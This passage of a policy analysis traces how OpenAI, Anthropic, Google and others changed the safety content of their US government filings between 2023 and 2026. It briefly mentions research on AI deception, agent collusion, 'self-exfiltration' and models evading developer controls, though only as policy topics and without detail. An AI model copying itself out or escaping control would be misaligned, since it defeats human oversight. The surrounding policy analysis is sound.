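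2. The other 400 or so words cover dangerous capabilities and licensing, which NTIA's questions don't mention. They make up 18% of the filing.
3. If the first group had disappeared only because OSTP asked about something else, the safety share would have fallen from about half to 18%. That is roughly 70% of the actual fall, which ended at 3%.

The remaining drop, from 18% to 3%, needs another explanation. The estimate overstates the effect of the questions on testing, because OpenAI could also have described its testing in response to OSTP's 2025 list. It understates the effect on licensing, because NTIA asked what a federal AI law should contain, and that may have encouraged OpenAI to make a proposal.

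NTIA also invited some of the complaints that companies made later. In question 7 it asked whether any accountability measures "unduly impact AI innovation and the competitiveness of U.S. developers", and in question 34 it asked whether requirements should be uniform across the country. OpenAI could have warned about China or state laws in 2023 while staying on topic, but it didn't. In 2025 OSTP didn't mention state laws as a problem, but OpenAI asked the federal government to override them. OpenAI's most distinctive request each year, for licenses in 2023 and for preemption in 2025, was largely its own idea.

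### The same notice drew different answers

In March 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all wrote to OSTP, working from the same list of topics and under the same page limit. Anthropic gave 20% of its text to safety, Google 8% and OpenAI 3%. If OSTP's wording alone had led companies to drop safety, Anthropic should have dropped it too.

OSTP's notice allowed respondents to discuss dangers that the companies barely mentioned, and some other respondents did. In *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit, recommended research in areas including tests for deception, ways to detect malicious group behavior among AI agents, and protection against "self-exfiltration", meaning a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. The institute also called for a federal center to identify "potentially dangerous capabilities".

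Yet the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also adapted to the new administration. Its submission opened with American leadership and the threat from DeepSeek, and the institute said it shared "the President's vision" of AI as an opportunity. It would accept restructuring or replacing the AI Safety Institute as long as some part of the government kept doing the work. The testing it proposed was voluntary. A nonprofit with no models to sell chose much the same framing as the companies, which suggests that the framing came at least partly from the notice and the politics around it.

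Other civil society groups paid less attention to what the administration wanted to hear. Carvão and colleagues report that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. A Harvard group warned that AI's power to manipulate voters posed "an existential challenge to free societies". The researchers found deep hostility to AI among 463 civil society responses that gave little detailed policy advice. Some of the writers wanted AI development to stop altogether.

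These responses show that the notice didn't prevent anyone from discussing risk, but not what a company would have written if its priorities had stayed the same. Civil rights groups exist to raise such concerns, and they weren't also hoping to sell AI to the government. Most of their concerns were about discrimination, surveillance or democracy, which wouldn't count as catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's autumn filing is harder to explain by the government's questions alone. The September notice had no questions that invited safety content, compared with three such topics in February, so OpenAI should have written less about safety. Instead, the share of its text about safety rose from 3% to 9%. Most of that text suited the consultation, but OpenAI's request for a better-staffed federal testing center isn't an obvious answer to a question about burdensome rules.

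### A broad question under Biden

NTIA's consultation was too narrow to compare well with the Action Plan round. OSTP's May 2023 request for national AI priorities is a closer match. OSTP also ran the Action Plan round, and the 2023 request covered subjects from jobs to climate change. Both rounds had page limits, though the 2023 limit of 10 pages was tighter. But the officials' attitude in 2023 was very different, and they wrote that "the United States must mitigate AI's risks" to get the full benefit of the technology.

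Four of the 29 questions OSTP asked in 2023 invited safety content. In the first two, it asked which measures would protect people's safety and how to reduce the risks of large language models. In Question 3, it asked about voluntary or mandatory oversight and named "registration, incentives, certification, or licensing" as possible models. Question 7 was about national security risks. These four made up 14% of the list, close to the 16% in February 2025. The 2023 questions were much more direct, however, and Question 3 gave any company that wanted licensing a clear opportunity to propose it.

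OSTP received 491 comments, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Google and IBM both responded, but neither took that opportunity. Both wanted flexible, risk-based rules and strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator". IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Google wrote mostly about building a federal AI workforce. It also proposed a National AI Security and Competitiveness Council to look for gaps in American research.

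Google was already writing about competitiveness in July 2023, when a sympathetic administration had asked it directly about safety. Its position on regulation had barely changed by March 2025, when Axios reported that it wanted "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations". IBM's preference for voluntary assessments in 2025 is also consistent with what it had told Biden's officials. For these two companies, comparing the Action Plan filings with the NTIA round probably exaggerates the change. The evidence is thin, because a short news article could easily have left out a few paragraphs on dangerous models.

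The same comparison isn't possible for OpenAI or Anthropic because neither has a confirmed response to OSTP's 2023 request. They may well have skipped it. OSTP's deadline was less than four weeks after NTIA's, and OSTP had promised to consider comments already submitted to NTIA.

Some of the research groups that did respond wanted much more than Google and IBM. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), who worked at the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued for a new frontier AI regulator with the power to enforce minimum standards. They also wanted the government to track data centers capable of training frontier models and make them check who their large customers were. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed voluntary testing. The difference between the two proposals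 resembles the retreat at OpenAI, though it may only reflect a difference of opinion between two organizations. Companies may not have been the only ones to lower their requests.

### A direct question about dangerous models

In February 2024 NTIA asked whether it is safe to let anyone download the weights of powerful models. Its questions covered the risks and the "safety-related or broader technical issues" in managing them. OpenAI and Google replied on March 27, about a year before their Action Plan filings.

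OpenAI wrote about 2,200 words, almost the same number as in 2023. It used "catastrophic" eight times, up from zero the year before. By the same rule as the earlier counts, about half of the text is safety content. Without the passages on how society should prepare for misuse, the share is still more than a third.

Much of this describes the company's Preparedness Framework, its own procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release:

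1. OpenAI tests each model in several areas, including cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous operation and CBRN threats.
2. It rates the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical.
3. It doesn't release a model with a high or critical rating unless safeguards bring the risk down to medium.
4. It doesn't even train a model with a critical rating unless safeguards can do the same.

OpenAI thought other developers should make similar assessments if their models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. Cheaper models seemed much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and testing them could use up a large part of a small developer's budget. For downloadable models, it wanted testers to try the modifications that a malicious user might make, since nobody can recall the weights after release. It admitted that the evidence on catastrophic risks was still insufficient: "we can't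 rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent."

This is strong evidence that the government's question affects what companies submit. When officials asked about dangerous models, OpenAI said a lot about them. It also had a commercial interest in doing so, because it kept its best models on its own servers, and doubts about open release mainly hurt competitors such as Meta.

The filing also shows that OpenAI began to retreat on regulation before Trump returned to office. It contains no request for licensing or registration, although the Biden administration was asking about dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that developers "should" assess catastrophic risks, but didn't propose a law requiring them to, and it praised the AI Safety Institute's "voluntary innovation-friendly" approach. Five months later it opposed California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost roughly as much to train.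 OpenAI may have considered licensing off topic because NTIA's focus was open weights, but it had raised licensing unprompted in 2023.

OpenAI also used the word "safety" less often. It appeared four times in 2024, or 1.8 times per 1,000 words, down from 4.0 per 1,000 words in 2023. The share of text about safety hardly changed.

In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google also called for policies to guard against "extreme risks" from future models that became skilled at manipulation, deception, cyberattacks or self-replication. It expected that some future models would justify a strong presumption against releasing their weights. It suggested a possible rule that developers first offer their most capable models through a controlled service and release the weights only after an extended period without major safety incidents. It added that companies shouldn't set the risk thresholds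 and "red lines" alone.

A year later Google wrote about CBRN tests but not about deception or self-replication. It evidently had views on those dangers and left them out when OSTP asked for national priorities. Its position on liability, by contrast, was already taking shape in 2024, when it argued that whoever is closest to a product's end use "should usually be held responsible" for the misuse of open models. But it also wanted frameworks to ensure that the original developers followed good safety practices. Its 2025 statement on misuse by customers was broader and had no such condition.

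### Subtracting everyone else's change

In principle, we can estimate how much the questions mattered by comparing a company with other respondents, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If nonprofits answered the same two notices as the company, their safety text should have shrunk for some of the same reasons. Subtracting their decline from the company's leaves the part that is specific to the company.

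OpenAI's use of "safety" fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per 1,000 words between the NTIA and Action Plan rounds, or by 86%. Nobody has published a matching figure for nonprofits, so suppose that theirs fell from 5.0 to 3.0, or by 40%:

86% − 40% = 46 percentage points

On these invented figures for nonprofits, a little over half of OpenAI's fall would be specific to OpenAI. Subtracting densities instead of percentages lowers that share to 43%, because OpenAI lost 3.5 uses per 1,000 words and the nonprofits lost 2.0, which leaves 1.5. Percentages make more sense here because a group that started with only one use per 1,000 words couldn't lose two.

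The true figure for nonprofits could be much higher than 40%. Fist and colleagues used "safety" twice in a summary of about 400 words in 2023, not counting the questions they copied from OSTP. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy didn't use it at all in its 2025 executive summary of about 500 words. Two short passages by different organizations are too little evidence to draw a conclusion about nonprofits, but if nonprofits as a group cut their use of the word by 86%, OpenAI's use would have fallen no more than theirs.

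A proper calculation needs organizations that answered both notices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable did, but they represent companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, would be better for comparing OSTP's two broad rounds. TechTarget reported that in 2023 the center asked for binding safety standards and a ban on some systems, such as mass facial surveillance. The Harvard researchers list it among the 2025 respondents. But one organization is too few, since a new director or a change in funding could alter what it writes.

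The subtraction also assumes that companies and nonprofits would have reacted to the new notice in the same way if nothing else had changed, which is doubtful. A nonprofit that works only on AI risk will discuss it under almost any heading, while a company with a dozen interests will move on to whichever ones the government lists. The nonprofits' decline would then understate how much the new questions affected companies, and subtracting it would leave some of that effect counted as a change in the companies themselves.

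Even with perfect data, the method couldn't separate the effect of the question from the effect of politics. Both changed between the two rounds and affected every respondent, so the decline in the nonprofits' safety content would reflect both. The rest of the company's decline would also partly reflect politics, because companies had federal contracts and regulation at stake that most nonprofits didn't. The question was also a political choice, since Biden's officials had decided to ask about accountability and Trump's decided to ask about dominance.

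Comparing filings under the same president avoids part of this problem. OpenAI gave about half of its text to safety in both of its known answers to Biden's officials, then 3% and 9% in its answers to Trump's. That share changed far more between presidents than between questions from the same president. But the two Biden notices were about accountability and dangerous models, while the two Trump notices were about dominance and burdensome rules. OpenAI is not known to have answered a broad question from Biden's officials or a direct one about dangerous models from Trump's. Google and IBM answered a broad question under Biden, and neither seems to have changed its position on regulation nearly as much as OpenAI did.

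## Did the companies' priorities change, or only their words?

OpenAI became less willing to accept binding rules on its models, starting while Joe Biden was still president. Anthropic's views seem to have changed much less than its requests did, at least until 2026. Google, Meta and IBM had less to retreat from. The filings alone can't support these judgments, because what a company writes to the government is poor evidence of what it cares about.

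### Why a filing reveals so little

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take almost no effort or money to send and that nobody can enforce. A filing comes close, because it commits nobody to anything. A company also has good reason to leave out anything the reader has already rejected, since a filing is unlikely to persuade an official who has mocked AI safety.

Suppose that a company that has stopped caring about safety leaves it out of its filing 95% of the time. A company that still cares, but expects a hostile reader, might leave it out 80% of the time. If the two kinds of company are equally common, the chance that a silent company has stopped caring is:

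95 ÷ (95 + 80) = 54%

That is barely better than a coin toss. With a friendly reader, the company that still cares might stay silent only 20% of the time, and silence would be much more informative:

95 ÷ (95 + 20) = 83%

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies to real filings. OpenAI's failure to mention licensing in March 2025 is weak evidence that its priorities changed. The same omission in March 2024 is better evidence, because Biden's officials had just asked about dangerous models.

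The government's questions and the renaming of some risks as national security explain part of the decline in safety text. Four explanations could account for the rest, and each makes a prediction about something other than the filings:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Priorities changed | Conduct and lobbying weaken too, and requests for safety rules stay away |
| The audience changed | Safety requests return when officials become receptive |
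| Companies delegated the work | A joint body files the missing safety text |
| The need was met | Companies point to their own published safety frameworks |

More than one can be true, even of the same company.

### The Frontier Model Forum's filing

The Frontier Model Forum responded to OSTP on March 14, 2025, a day after OpenAI and Google. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nearly all of the response, which is roughly 790 words long, is about safety. It uses the word "safety" eight times, not counting "biosafety". That is about 10 uses per 1,000 words, two and a half times OpenAI's rate in 2023. In seven of the eight uses, "security" appears in the same phrase, usually "national security and public safety".

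The Forum wanted the government to invest in the science of measuring what AI systems can do, and in procedures for modeling and reducing the most serious threats. It asked for testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, and for closer work with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's. It also supported programs for "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts".

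A joint body, the Forum, did file safety text, as the delegation explanation predicts. If its entire text were added to each member's own filing, the safety share would rise from 3% to about 15% for OpenAI, from 8% to 25% for Google, and from 20% to 35% for Anthropic. Delegation would then account for about a quarter of OpenAI's fall since 2023 and a third of Anthropic's.

This greatly overstates each company's safety content, because it counts the whole of a document shared by six companies as each company's own. It also leaves out AI Progress, another joint body to which all three companies belonged, which sent OSTP about 2,200 words on copyright. Adding those words as well brings the safety share back down to 11% for OpenAI, 16% for Google and 23% for Anthropic.

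The content of the Forum's filing is a bigger problem for this explanation than the word count. The Forum did not ask for licenses, registration, mandatory tests or incident reports, so it did not take up the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped supporting. It said its work focused mainly on CBRN and cyber threats, and it never mentioned a model escaping human control. Anthropic and Google also asked for government testing in their own filings, which they would probably not have needed to do if they had left safety to the Forum.

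Delegation is more plausible for Meta and Amazon, which seem to have written almost nothing about catastrophic risk themselves. Their membership may also help explain why the Forum asked for so little, since a group that speaks for six competitors will probably say only what the most reluctant of them can accept.

### Did company frameworks replace the requests?

When the companies wrote to NTIA in June 2023, none had published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic published the first that September. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. By March 2025, a company could fairly have told OSTP that the industry was already doing part of what it had proposed in 2023.

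Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic argued that its safety framework had solved the problem. Anthropic's filing didn't mention its framework, and OpenAI's few lines on safety were about a federal office rather than its own procedures, which it had described at length to NTIA a year earlier. If the companies believed their frameworks had solved the problem, it is surprising that they didn't say so, because an administration looking for reasons not to regulate would have welcomed the argument.

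Both companies later argued that voluntary frameworks did not remove the need for regulation. Anthropic cited similar policies at other companies as a reason to make them compulsory. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the world needed more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". The frameworks may have made some executives feel less urgency about regulation in 2025, but there is no sign of it in what they wrote.

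### What the companies did

What companies do is better evidence of their priorities than what they write, because acting usually takes money or effort. The broadest measure of their conduct is in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 16 companies that had signed the safety commitments first made in July 2023. The paper divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company uses outside testers, and gives a company a point only when its own public documents show that it has done what the item describes.

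OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and IBM, scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have security arrangements that it keeps private, which is often sensible, and the scoring favors companies that publish a lot. A bigger limitation is that the scores can't show whether conduct was getting better or worse between 2023 and 2025. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, and they stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, ten weeks before OpenAI filed its Action Plan response. The scores do suggest that how much a company writes about safety is a poor guide to its conduct, since OpenAI scored highest and then wrote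 less about safety than Anthropic or Google did.

Change over time is easier to see in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company publishes a log of revisions. On March 31, 2025, less than four weeks after its cautious filing, Anthropic added a danger level for models that could substantially help a modestly funded state program develop CBRN weapons. In May it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, but it also activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The record from that spring is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that the company had lost interest in catastrophic risk.

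The large retreat came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model only in two situations:

1. Anthropic is clearly ahead, with no competitor about to build a similar model. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
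2. Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

This leaves out the situation that is probably most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive defended the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

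Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then became more positive. They point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, that the old promise already had an escape clause, and that the company will now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

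The change also makes it harder to tell whether companies' priorities shifted or they were adapting to their audience. Anthropic (2026) listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for restructuring the policy. If that is true, the political climate in Washington affected the company's policy as well as its choice of words. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the industry for the competition it complained about. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, because companies had not pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund similarly criticize Anthropic, arguing that if competition keeps any company from stopping alone, Anthropic has even more reason to demand regulation.

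That winter, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The dispute was about how the government would use AI, so Anthropic's refusal is only indirect evidence of its priorities on catastrophic risk. But it shows that the company would openly defy this administration on at least one subject, which makes it harder to explain its mild filing of March 2025 as simple timidity.

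Lobbying on actual bills also reveals more than a response to a consultation, because a bill might pass. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 shouldn't face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. That same year, it suggested licenses to NTIA. The two positions are compatible, because the licenses were for future models, but they suggest that OpenAI was less keen on regulation than its 2023 filing implied. Its opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is consistent with that.

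Anthropic, by contrast, was friendlier to California's bills and lobbied against the 2025 attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. Industry groups connected to Google opposed both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models.

### Safety requests returned in 2026

In spring 2026, the administration became worried about frontier models. The cause was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the change. Officials who had dismissed safety concerns a year earlier were discussing a formal government review of new models before release. They opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models through CAISI. (The article's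 author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the account of the planned review comes from the *New York Times*.)

OpenAI's request for mandatory testing followed on June 2. It asked for evaluations of misalignment, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. It had written about none of these dangers in March 2025. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) published a list of its policy priorities that began with the safety of frontier models and put energy after schools, jobs and deepfakes.

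Safety vocabulary also returned. In his July post on state and federal action, Lehane used the word "safety" 19 times in about 1,450 words, or 13 times per 1,000. The rate was 0.5 in the March 2025 filing, which he had also signed. The comparison is a little unfair because the post was about safety and the filing covered everything OpenAI wanted, but the choice of subject is part of the change.

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's earlier requests, such as transparency laws and export controls, were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". This admission that Anthropic had asked for less than it thought necessary because it didn't expect to get more is the most direct evidence for the audience explanation.

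Amodei's second reason was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so strict laws might have missed them. Now, he wrote, the risks were "clearly here". The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't match what Anthropic did. The company asked for more in its 2023 filings than in March 2025, when the evidence of danger was stronger. Political feasibility explains that sequence better than the strength of the evidence does.

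The events of 2026 still don't prove the audience explanation, because Mythos alarmed officials and gave the companies new evidence at the same time. The companies might have resumed making safety requests that summer even if they had ignored officials' attitudes.

There are also signs that OpenAI wasn't just repeating what officials wanted to hear. The White House issued an executive order on AI that same week, under which developers would submit models voluntarily, while OpenAI wanted mandatory testing. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI preferred CAISI, a civilian body. But OpenAI had other audiences too. Members of Congress released a draft AI bill that week, and three large states had already advanced frontier safety laws.

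Political caution explains Anthropic's timing less well, because the company went back to asking for binding rules in July 2025, long before officials changed their minds. If Anthropic was holding back for political reasons in March 2025, it did so for only a few months.

### Requests that also suit the companies

The safety requests of 2026 may serve the companies' commercial interests. The clearest example is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about them. Amodei is right that developers can't recall such models or update their safeguards. But both companies make their money from closed models, and strict rules on open ones would hurt competitors that give theirs away. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory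 capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out.

OpenAI's warnings are also hard to take at face value because it made them while supporting open models. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter in favor of open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. OpenAI could believe that openness is good in general but dangerous for the most capable systems, though it hasn't said how capable a system must be before openness becomes dangerous.

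The June proposals deserve the same suspicion. In a commentary on OpenAI's paper, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that its "mandatory" testing comes closer to "advisory". CAISI couldn't stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would matter less when testers were busy. Khan also found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the tests meant to replace them, many of which don't exist yet. If Congress passed the override first, state protections could disappear years before the federal ones worked.

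OpenAI also proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. This is a sensible precaution for a government, but it would also favor companies that already work with the testers, such as OpenAI.

Anthropic's framework contains more provisions that would burden Anthropic itself. It includes options for the government to block a model, and Anthropic (2026) opposed overriding state laws unless a federal law was at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic proposed for its registry in 2023, but the financial tests would exempt almost every startup, which weakens the objection that the rules are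 a barrier to new competitors.

In October 2026, however, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

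Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) wrote that Anthropic's draft AI bill "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". He argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic replied that the bill represented its June framework. However, Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) reported that the company would rewrite part of it.

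Anthropic's reply is only partly convincing. The framework did suggest that the government might have to go through the courts, and that lawmakers could start with a light version. But under one of its options, an agency could act when an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without having to show that the harm was imminent. An evaluator can sometimes show that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but can rarely show that an attack is imminent, so Anthropic was asking for less in private than it had discussed in public.

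Anthropic could say, as Amodei did about its earlier requests, that it was proposing what Congress might accept. That defense is weaker in October 2026 than it would have been in March 2025, because politicians were already prepared to propose more than Anthropic was asking for. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from two House members.

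Commercial interest therefore probably shaped which safety rules each company supported and how strict those rules were. It explains less well why the requests disappeared and then came back, because the companies had that interest the whole time. OpenAI's 2023 licensing plan, for example, could also have kept out rivals. Far more money is at stake now, but a company with more to lose from regulation should have kept quiet in 2026, and OpenAI spoke up instead.

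### Which explanations fit which company

| Company | Priorities changed | Audience changed | Delegated | Need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on binding rules | Yes, on wording and timing | Slightly | No |
| Anthropic | Partly, from 2026 | Yes, in March 2025 | Slightly | No |
| Google | Little sign of it | Partly | Slightly | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
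| Meta | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Possibly | Unclear |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | Unclear |
| IBM | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | No, not a member | Unclear |

OpenAI had already stopped supporting licensing by 2024, when its audience in government was still receptive to such proposals, so politics can't be the main reason for that change. Politics explains more of why OpenAI said so little about dangerous models in 2025 and suddenly took an interest in them in 2026. Its priorities may have shifted again since, but it still hasn't returned to the idea that the government could refuse permission for a model.

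In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts frontier safety bill, which suggests that their priorities really differ. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions. Both companies were addressing the same legislature within weeks of each other, so a difference in audience can't explain the gap.

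The best explanation for Anthropic's March 2025 filing is that the company tailored it to its audience. Anthropic was strengthening parts of its own safety policy at the time, and it asked for binding rules again within months. The weaker promise to pause and the leaked bill are more worrying. They could be the start of a real change in priorities, or the result of Anthropic repeatedly asking for what it thinks it can get, though after enough compromises the difference may not matter much to outsiders.

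Google looks the most consistent of the frontier developers. It preferred flexible rules and existing regulators in 2023, and it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. The body would test models before release, at first voluntarily, and its reviews might later become binding. The proposal goes further than Google's March 2025 filing, so the audience probably had some effect on what the company proposed, but the change is modest because Google has always favored standards.

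Meta's position has hardly changed. It has argued for open models since at least 2024, and Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg was still describing broad access to AI as a safeguard in July 2026. Microsoft probably backed away from licensing, but it has since agreed to give the government early access to its models. Its 2025 filing is too poorly documented to establish why its position changed. IBM preferred light, voluntary measures in both periods.

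It is also a simplification to treat a company as having a single set of priorities. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Some of those researchers may well have held similar views in March 2025, but OpenAI's filing that month came from its global affairs office.
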